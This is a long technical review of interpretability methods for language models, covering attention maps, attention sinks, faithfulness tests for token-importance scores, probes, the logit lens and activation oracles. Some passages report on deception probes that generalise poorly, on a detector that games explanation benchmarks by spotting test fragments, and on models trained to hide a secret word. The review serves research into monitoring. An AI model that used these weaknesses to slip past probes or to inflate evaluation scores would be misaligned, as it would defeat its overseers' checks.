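Nearly all of these experiments used small recurrent models, most of which sorted texts into a few classes. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that the findings may not carry over to tasks in which attention is crucial. A translation model, for instance, gets substantially worse when its attention weights are made equal. Transformers depend on attention even more, because it is their only way to move information between positions. Researchers can also train a model to keep its attention weights low on words it demonstrably relies on.

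In a transformer, attention weights are harder to interpret in later layers because every layer mixes information across positions again. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that from the third layer on, attention strongly blends information from other tokens into each position, although the original token often remained identifiable. In the prompt "The capital of France is", a weight of 0.7 on "France" in layer 20 applies to a vector that may also contain information about "capital".

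Information can also take many routes. In each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, information about the first of five tokens can stay where it is or move to a later position. It can reach the last token through 82,251 different sequences of positions, and each move can go through any of 32 heads. One head's attention weight on the first token describes one step on some of these routes.

A heatmap of a single head leaves out the other 1,151 in the model, but averaging across heads can be just as misleading. If one head in a layer gives "France" a weight of 0.9 and the other 31 give it 0.01, the average is below 0.04, even though the answer may depend on that one head. Attention maps also leave out the MLP layers. Bastings and Filippova conclude that developers who want to know which input words mattered should use methods designed to show this by following the calculation from input to output.

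### Weights and the vectors they multiply

Even for a single head at a single position, the size of a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the length of the transformed vector that the weight multiplies, $x_j W_V W_O$. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8, and that token's transformed vector has a length of 0.1. The contribution then has a length of 0.08. A second token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3, almost four times as much, even though the first token dominates the heatmap.

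Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these products in BERT, an early transformer that uses the text on both sides of each token. The lengths of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22 per cent around a head's average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at these tokens were short, so the tokens contributed little. The correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator but close to zero for ordinary words.

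This explained the older puzzle of why changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words in this way. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75, but the weights showed no such pattern. In a German-to-English translation model, the products matched German words with their English counterparts more accurately than the weights did.

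Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales is an improvement, but the product doesn't account for direction. Two contributions of length 0.3 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers. The product measures how much a position contributed to one head's output, which can differ from how much it contributed to the model's answer.

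In a long text, many different sets of weights give exactly the same head output, even when the vectors being weighted stay fixed. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) shows that this happens once the number of tokens exceeds the width of the head by more than one. The heads in Qwen3-8B have a width of 128, so it happens from 130 tokens on. When a head attends over 1,000 tokens, its weights can vary in at least 871 dimensions without changing what it adds to the stream.

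Naim and Asher nevertheless defend attention. They propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect, and call the unique remainder efficient attention. In their experiments, Wiegreffe and Pinter's original and adversarial weights had the same efficient attention, and swapping in different efficient weights changed the prediction. This is a reasonable way to discard differences that don't matter. But they also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, so that people can still read them as shares of attention, and this is false in general. For example, suppose three tokens have transformed vectors that are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1, with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Removing the part that has no effect changes the weights to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These still add up to 1 and give the same output of 0.97, but people can't read the negative weight as a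 share of attention.

### Attention sinks

Large language models often put most of their attention on a token with almost no meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80 per cent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token, which is usually a marker that opens the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The pattern was stronger in larger models. Across 170 prompts, 46 per cent of heads in the version with 8 billion parameters gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 78 per cent in the version with 405 billion. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the highest weight in 98 per cent of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

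The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere. If it puts nearly all of it on a token whose transformed vector is very short, it adds almost nothing to the stream. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in another model, Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the first token. In their example, the vector at the apostrophe is the longest and the one at the first token is the shortest. At most positions, then, this head's heatmap shows a very strong focus even though the head is adding almost nothing to the stream.

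Sinks also distort the rest of the map. If the first token gets a weight of 0.8, the other tokens share the remaining 0.2. Software that hides the first token and rescales the rest would display a weight of 0.02 as 0.10, and a reader couldn't tell that the head was barely active.

Sinks are still important to how a model works. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which the opening marker always came first, then removed it. The sink disappeared, and the models' loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the probability given to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. The models had not been trained on text without the marker, so unfamiliarity may account for some of the increase. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a deep network from blending its positions together until they become hard to distinguish. In Gemma, replacing a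 single word affected the other positions much more widely when the marker was missing.

Attention sinks can also serve different functions. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of head with similar attention patterns in transformers that process images. One kind used the sink to do nothing, and the vectors there were less than a fifth of the normal length. The other kind copied the same information from the sink to many positions. Setting the sink's vector to zero made little difference to the first kind but disrupted the second. The balance between the two kinds may differ in language models, but the result shows that even a clear attention pattern can be ambiguous until somebody examines the vectors or intervenes on the model.

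### Raising attention on purpose

If attention weights measured how much a token helps, giving more attention to helpful tokens should improve a model. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this with function words. They hypothesised that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry context through a sentence. They added a constant to the score of every such token before softmax, in all heads and layers. At the strongest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent.

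The models did not consistently make better use of context as a result. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed no significant improvement, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse. OPT-1.3B improved over short distances but got slightly worse over longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.

Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, but many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where attention may not have increased. They ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds, and every model had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters. They also applied the same push to every head. If only a few heads make good use of function words, the push could help those heads but disrupt the others, producing no net gain. The result is evidence against using average attention to measure usefulness, but it doesn't show whether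 particular heads would benefit.

Another of their experiments suggests a possible reason for the null result. Inserting new commas near clause boundaries reduced prediction errors compared with inserting random words, although the random words went in at different places, which makes the comparison less clear. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a comma helps because of what the model computes at the comma's position, and that increasing attention to an existing comma doesn't change that computation.

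Their remaining argument, that the decline of attention with distance does not determine recall, is weaker. They tested whether models could recall a name from 80 tokens back rather than choose one of three distractors. OPT-1.3B succeeded 84 per cent of the time and the smaller Llama 58.5 per cent. But attention declined less in OPT than in Llama, so in this pair the model with the smaller decline also had better recall.

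### What a head could have copied

Attention weights reliably show where a head could have taken information from. A high weight means only that the head could have copied something from that position. A low weight is more informative because it limits how much the head can have copied. For example, a weight of 0.001 on a vector of length 3 gives a contribution of length 0.003, which is negligible beside one of length 0.3. If the vector's length is known, a low weight can therefore show that the head took almost nothing from that position. This result covers only one head at one step on one prompt, and the same information may have arrived by another route.

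For positive claims, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by ablation or similar methods. Induction heads are the best-known success of this approach. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token A appears a second time, an induction head attends to the token B that followed A the first time, and its output raises the logit of B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head raises the logit of "sat".

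In the small models where researchers first found this mechanism, it takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", the later head attends to "sat" because of that record, not because of the word's meaning, and copies "sat". The later head's heatmap shows only that "cat" attends to "sat", so the weights alone do not explain why a head attends where it does.

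The definition of an induction head requires an effect on the output as well as an attention pattern, and testing on random tokens rules out the possibility that the model is just reciting familiar phrases. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model's tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They studied 34 transformers and ablated single heads more than 50,000 times. Removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models. For large models they had mainly correlations, such as induction heads forming during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning suddenly improves. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context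 learning in large models.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence to somewhat larger models, which had to learn the pattern in a synthetic sequence of tokens. The researchers set the output of every induction head to zero and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other heads. Without induction heads, the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, whereas removing the random heads made little or no difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so other parts of that model must also have been able to do part of the task.

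## How token-importance explanations are tested

An attention map shows one step inside one head. Token-importance methods instead give each token in the prompt a single score for its overall influence on the model's answer. Somebody checking why a model rejected a loan application could use these scores to see whether the answer depended on the applicant's income or their postcode. Software can calculate the scores for any open model, but it is harder to find out whether they are right.

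Many methods start from gradients. Let $p$ be the probability of the model's answer, and let $x_{i,c}$ be the $c$-th number in the embedding of token $i$. A common score for the token is

$$s_i = \sum_c x_{i,c}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_{i,c}} .$$

Each derivative measures how fast $p$ would change as that number changes, and software can calculate all of them in one backward pass through the network. Multiplying by $x_{i,c}$ gives a rough estimate of how far $p$ would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. Integrated gradients refines the estimate by averaging the derivatives over many steps between a blank input and the real one. LIME, another popular method, uses no derivatives. It runs the model on many copies of the text with random words missing, then fits a weighted sum that predicts the results.

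Gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes, so they can mislead. Suppose a model computes the probability that a review is positive as $\sigma$ of a total, and that "superb" and "gripping" each add 5 to a total that would otherwise be 0. With both words present, the probability is 0.99995. A small change in the total barely affects this probability, so the gradient is almost zero for both words. Yet deleting both would cut the probability to 0.5.

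### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The obvious check is to delete the words with the highest scores and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures that researchers still use. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer $j$ on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-scoring words, which they call the rationale. Then

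$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the rationale, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, so it should be small, despite its name. In the example above, the rationale "superb" scores 0.007 on both. The word is enough to produce the answer, but deleting it barely changes the probability because "gripping" is still there. With both words in the rationale, comprehensiveness rises to 0.5 and sufficiency falls to zero.

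The size of the rationale affects both measures, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged them over rationales containing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. They also scored random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention, 0.142 for gradients, 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random rankings. On a task of checking claims against evidence, attention scored 0.037 and random rankings 0.034. The benchmark had no statistical test of whether a difference that small could be due to chance.

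These are not the only measures that researchers call faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent. One checks only whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on a baseline input. Integrated gradients pass this test by construction, whatever the text. Measures of faithfulness for explanations in ordinary sentences can also disagree substantially, as Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*

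### Text that the model never saw in training

If a test keeps only the top-ranked fifth of the words in a review, the model receives a string of disconnected words unlike almost anything in its training data. Its confidence may then fall because important words were deleted or because the input no longer makes sense. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe the problem more precisely in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. For a particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. They imagine a version of BERT that learned to classify single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token and compares the two predictions.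 But this model never saw a lone mask token while learning the task, so its prediction for one depends largely on arbitrary things such as the random numbers it started from. Every importance score in the experiment is calculated from that prediction, so the scores depend on those arbitrary things too.

They then measured how much the method of removal matters by removing the same randomly chosen words in five ways and recording the accuracy of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. Replacing the words' embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10 percentage points more than replacing the words with mask tokens did. Because the same words were missing in both cases, the extra loss came from the method of removal.

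Their remedy is to train the model on damaged text as well, adding to each training batch a copy of every example with 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on damaged text rose by as much as 22.9. Random search, one of their methods, tries up to about a thousand random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the test. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness of its explanations fell from 56 to 32 points after this training. Much of the earlier score had apparently come from the model's erratic response to damaged text.

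LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Simple trial and error therefore found better-scoring sets of words that LIME had missed. This doesn't mean that LIME picks worse words than chance, because random search optimises the test score directly.

When a researcher retrains a model on damaged text, the explanation describes the retrained model instead of the original. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) nevertheless includes such training in its definition of faithfulness. Importance scores must predict the effects of a set of interventions, and the model must have trained on inputs altered in the same way. Removal tests on most ordinary chatbots would probably fail this demanding standard.

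A developer could also exploit the difference between whole and damaged texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a detector that recognises when an input is a fragment from the test, so that the system can respond differently to it. The paper reports that, on a set of medical questions, this trick raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the model's performance on whole texts.

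Some researchers use a gentler method called soft removal, in which a token with an importance score of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of staying in the text. The test sets the embeddings of the tokens it removes to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test is also flawed, because a method can look better on sufficiency just by keeping more of the text. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's 0.3, the first keeps eight tokens in ten and the second three. They correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power that gives all the methods the same average. With this correction, no method was consistently the best on sufficiency for Llama and Mistral models. The comparison is fairer, but the test still zeroes embeddings, which was among the more harmful kinds of damage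 in the BERT experiments.

### Comparing explanations with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model unchanged and damage the text in two ways. Deletion removes every word outside the rationale. Retrieval infill keeps the text at its original length by replacing those words with words from other examples, excluding any that would give away an answer. With each method, they check whether the rationale does better than random sets of the same number of tokens. The damage is similar for the rationale and the random sets, so its effect should largely cancel out in the comparison.

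Their worked example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. With no text at all, the score is 0.50. The attention method picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". With everything else deleted, the model's score is 0.72, so the share of the original signal that survives is

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79 .$$

The rationale beats 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 per cent. When infill turns the phrase into "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61, the surviving share is 0.39 and the win rate is 68 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty label this result "weakly faithful", although anything above 60 per cent is faithful on their own scale.

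The example is only an illustration. Five words make ten pairs, so 50 random draws would repeat many of them. The 92 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by their formula it corresponds to a p-value of 5/51, or about 0.10. In the experiments, they averaged win rates over up to 500 texts per task.

The experiments covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: short film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News), and e-SNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The rationale was the 20 per cent of tokens ranked highest by attention or gradients. Random words would get a win rate of 50 per cent.

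| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, IMDB | 94.9% | 96.3% |

The largest gap was 44 points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. With deletion, its attention and gradient explanations look about equally good. With infill, gradients still win 83 per cent of the time, but attention does worse than random words. In 5 of the 28 attention comparisons, changing the removal method moved the result across the 55 per cent threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Infill gave higher win rates than deletion for most models on long reviews, so it is not simply the stricter test.

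Explanations did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 settings that used deletion (seven models, four tasks and two explanation methods). Fourteen of the 18 used gradients and four used attention. Nine had win rates between 45 and 50 per cent and may be no different from chance, since the confidence intervals published for a few settings extend about two to six points either way. The clearer failures include GPT-2 on e-SNLI, where gradients beat random words only 29.5 per cent of the time.

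In the "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" example, gradients in Llama 3.1 gave the highest score to "a", and this rationale beat none of the random sets. The method often gave high scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Attention sinks may be partly responsible, because a small change at a position that most heads attend to could affect the whole network.

Agreement with people did not predict these results. On e-SNLI, where annotators had marked the words that justify each answer, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much each explanation overlapped with those words. Across three models, the correlation between overlap and win rate stayed between -0.04 and 0.04. They had enough examples to detect a correlation of about 0.14, so a weaker link is possible.

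Plausibility can even rise as faithfulness falls. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions in languages such as Hindi and Bengali, quote the words that supported each answer, and explain it in either the same language or English. With English explanations, the overlap between Qwen2.5-7B's quotations and human rationales on e-SNLI in Bengali rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But masking the quoted words changed the model's answer less often. In Hindi, the share of answers that changed fell from 72 to 46 per cent. The model's accuracy hardly differed between the two conditions, so it is unlikely that answers changed less often because the model understood the questions less well.

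*ICE* has other limits. Its main models are all small by current standards, and it averages attention over every layer and head, which could hide a few informative heads. Some of the models could barely do the tasks. In a test of different prompts, GPT-2 got between 31 and 34 per cent of e-SNLI questions right, about what guessing among three answers would get. The win rate of its gradient explanations ranged from 15 to 69 per cent depending on the wording of the prompt.

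The main weakness is that nobody knew which words the models used. Basu and Chakraborty claim that agreement between removal methods is a good sign. Their evidence is four cases in which gradients selected an obviously irrelevant word, and a few in which both methods gave high win rates. The high win rates cannot confirm the test, because they are the test's own results. A model with a known rule for its answers would be a better check.

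### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Another control applies the same explanation method to a network with random weights. If the explanation looks sensible, a similar explanation of a trained network is poor evidence about what training produced.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this control for image classifiers. It compared the pixels highlighted for a trained network with those highlighted for a network with random weights and for one trained on random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For a handwritten zero, several methods highlighted a neat zero even when the network had learned random labels and could do no better than guess, so the highlighted shape came mostly from the image.

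The result of this control depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built tasks on which guided backpropagation, a method that failed the original checks, did as well as plain gradients. The output of a network with random weights still depends on its input, so an explanation of that network could in principle be faithful. The control shows whether a finding depends on training, and the random words in *ICE* show whether the explanation picked better words than chance, so a method could pass either test and fail the other.

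*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to interpretability as a whole. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis had not corrected for the fact that, when so many spots are tested, some will match by chance. The paper reports a similar result from a version of BERT with random weights, where parts of the activations correlate with whether a film review is positive. As with the salmon, a standard correction should remove these correlations.

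Other false findings remain after the correction. The paper trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict a review's sentiment from the activations at each layer of BERT, and then does the same for 100 versions of BERT with random weights. The probe on the trained BERT easily beats guessing at every layer, but its performance never differs significantly from that of the probes on the random networks.

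A network with random weights can do this because its layers scramble the words without erasing them. A probe can then learn that certain patterns, such as those that "awful" produces, go with negative reviews. So BERT's apparent knowledge of sentiment could be mostly information in the input plus what the probe learned. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, and BERT's advantage over the random networks did grow in later layers. In the paper's probes for the latitude and longitude of places, the final layers of a small trained model called Pythia clearly beat controls that kept the trained embeddings but had random layers.

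### Explanations as statistical estimates

In the proposed test, a researcher chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks. If $k$ of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is $(1+k)/(B+1)$. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them scores that high. For token importance, the measure could be the correlation between the importance scores and the actual effects of removing each token.

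*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat every explanation in this way, as an estimate from limited data that they test against specific alternatives. It describes an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, and defines its error as

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

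Here $\mu$ weights each question by how much it matters, and $D$ measures how wrong an answer is. Researchers must also say what kinds of explanation they allow, such as short lists of words. Then they can ask whether one explanation has the lowest error or several tie.

Suppose we test only whether a set of words in the film review is enough to produce the answer. "Superb" alone, "gripping" alone and the two together all do almost equally well, and favoring shorter explanations gives no reason to pick one single word over the other. Deleting one word and then both would show that either word is enough on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same point for a tiny program with two redundant pathways, where interventions on each pathway reduce three equally good explanations to one. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would do this. The paper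 therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well, with a measure of uncertainty and the alternatives that the tests ruled out.

One objection is that better methods would solve these problems without a general theory. The paper replies that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. It also concedes that researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. They would have to disclose the choice, which helps readers judge the result but doesn't make the choice a good one. The paper sensibly exempts exploratory work from these demands, since such work is meant to produce hypotheses for later tests.

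### When several removal tests agree

Removal tests are still useful because they are interventions, so they can provide evidence that a model used certain words, which a heatmap alone cannot. They also seem to respond to what a network has learned. In experiments with image classifiers, *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that deletion scores became much worse when the weights were random, although they stayed slightly better than those of a random heatmap.

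The evidence for an explanation is strongest when tests that damage the text in different ways agree. Deletion leaves a short, broken text, while infill keeps the text at full length but adds words that were not in the original. On e-SNLI, Qwen 2.5's attention explanations beat random words about 77 per cent of the time under both tests. An artefact of deletion alone would be unlikely to produce the same figure with infill. The two tests could still share an error, because both remove four fifths of the original tokens.

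Agreement between tests means much less when they remove text in the same way. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method of scoring sentences beat existing methods in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets. Its graphs are different from the attribution graphs that Anthropic uses. Both measures in these comparisons relied on replacing sentences with end-of-sequence tokens. If that replacement favours a certain kind of score, it could have affected all 40 results.

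Tests that remove a word in different ways can all give the wrong result that the word is unimportant. Deleting "superb" from the example review lowers the probability by 0.007, and masking it or replacing it with a neutral word would lower it by about the same amount. Yet "superb" would decide the answer if "gripping" were not there.

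## Reading information from internal activations

Deleting words from a prompt can show which words affected the answer, but not what the model derived from them. To learn that, researchers record the model's activations and try to read information from them. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations; apply the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers; or train a second language model to translate the activations into words.

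### Linear probes

If $x$ is the residual stream at one layer and position, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They run the model on several thousand labelled statements and record $x$ at the last token of each. Leaving the model unchanged, they then adjust $w$ and $b$ to minimise

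$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[y_n \log p_n + (1-y_n)\log(1-p_n)\big],$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on statements that they held back. For Qwen3-8B, such a probe has only 4,097 adjustable numbers. It also costs very little to run because the model computes the activations anyway, which is why developers now use probes to watch for misuse, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes.

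As the probes on random versions of BERT showed, a probe can do well even if the model has not computed the property. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could memorise that the activation for "walk" goes with the label "verb" (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for such memorisation. The researcher assigns each word a random part of speech, relabels the whole dataset with these assignments, and trains the same kind of probe on it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 on the random ones may be doing little more than memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes of similar accuracy on this task.

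But low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored about 94 per cent on real parts of speech and 74 per cent on random labels. It was the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations record which word is present, which is all the random task requires.

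A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought would succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the chain a state was. The controls used labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserved this shortcut, and all 50 of the main probes still beat their controls.

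### Information that a model does not use

A selective probe that works on held-out data is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, if one direction in the residual stream encodes that a prompt is in English and no later layer reads from that direction, a probe could identify English prompts correctly every time even though that direction has no effect on the answer.

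Researchers can test for use by removing what the probe reads,

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w ,$$

and running the remaining layers from $x'$. Since $w \cdot x'$ is always zero, the probe now gives the same output for every text. If the model's answers change more than they do after the removal of a random direction, they depended on something in the direction $w$. If they don't change, the model may still use the property, because another direction could hold a second copy.

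*Legible Failures* (2026) tested the effect of changing information in a model's activations rather than removing it. Eight models had to keep track of which items in a prompt belonged together, and a probe read the answer from their activations. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, the researchers shifted the activation towards the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, even though the researchers did not use the correct answers to choose the shift. Where the shift corrected an answer, the right information had already been present when the model answered wrongly. This shows that the information can affect the output, but not that the model normally relies on the direction of the shift when it answers correctly.

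### Probes on new data

A probe may also learn cues specific to its training data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate how likely a model's answers are to be correct. A probe scores 1 if it ranks the answers perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance.

| Layer that the probe reads in Llama | Familiar data | New dataset | Trained on a different task |
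|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

The two layers look similar on familiar data, so an ordinary held-out test would not have shown that one of them fails completely on a different task.

Probes for deception have a related problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured them by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. A single probe for every kind of deception improved AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. The pair of instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance.

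*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that even ordinary typos break probes, because they cause a large shift in the activation at the misspelt token, though the shift fades quickly over later tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long texts and multi-turn conversations. By contrast, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* trained 768 probes and found that small numerical differences between computing set-ups did not harm the probes that read the prompt.

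Some probes do work on inputs that differ from their training data. *Legible Failures* found that a probe trained once detected errors better than the models' own confidence did, even with unfamiliar vocabulary, unfamiliar distracting text or a different amount of interference. This was true for all six models when one of these changed, and for five of them when two changed at once.

### The logit lens

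A probe needs labelled examples of a property that somebody has already thought of. The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. It takes the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and skips straight to the output:

$$\text{lens}_\ell(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{norm}(x^{(\ell)})\, W_U\big).$$

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's stream into logits. For "The capital of France is", the lens might rank "France" first halfway through the network and "Paris" first a few layers later, which would suggest when the answer formed. But the lens can show only single tokens, and it may produce nonsense if the information is in a form that later layers have yet to convert.

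Researchers can also apply $W_U$ to one direction in the stream to see which tokens it promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. The lens listed green-related tokens for both. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature seems to concern green in hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it did change the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

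Anthropic built ten such groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one in each group that would change the answer. Given examples of text that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Adding the lens tokens improved the score only to 0.446. Replacing those tokens with the later features that each feature feeds into improved it to 0.381, which is still poor.

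### Activation oracles

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea with about a million training examples, including yes-or-no classifications, questions about a model's instructions, and predictions of the text before or after an activation.

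The oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, software adds an activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

In one test, 20 versions of a Gemma model had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

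An oracle can answer correctly through text inversion, by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering as any reader of the prompt could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional people and used prompts that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open models identified attributes such as favourite foods about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35 per cent of the time. The oracles recovered some information that was not in the prompt, but not reliably.

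Oracles also tend to guess when they have little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced these errors by asking each question ten times and keeping only answers that came up at least eight times. In a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but left only about a fifth of the cases with an answer. Extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to make their oracles better than linear probes.

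### Natural language autoencoders

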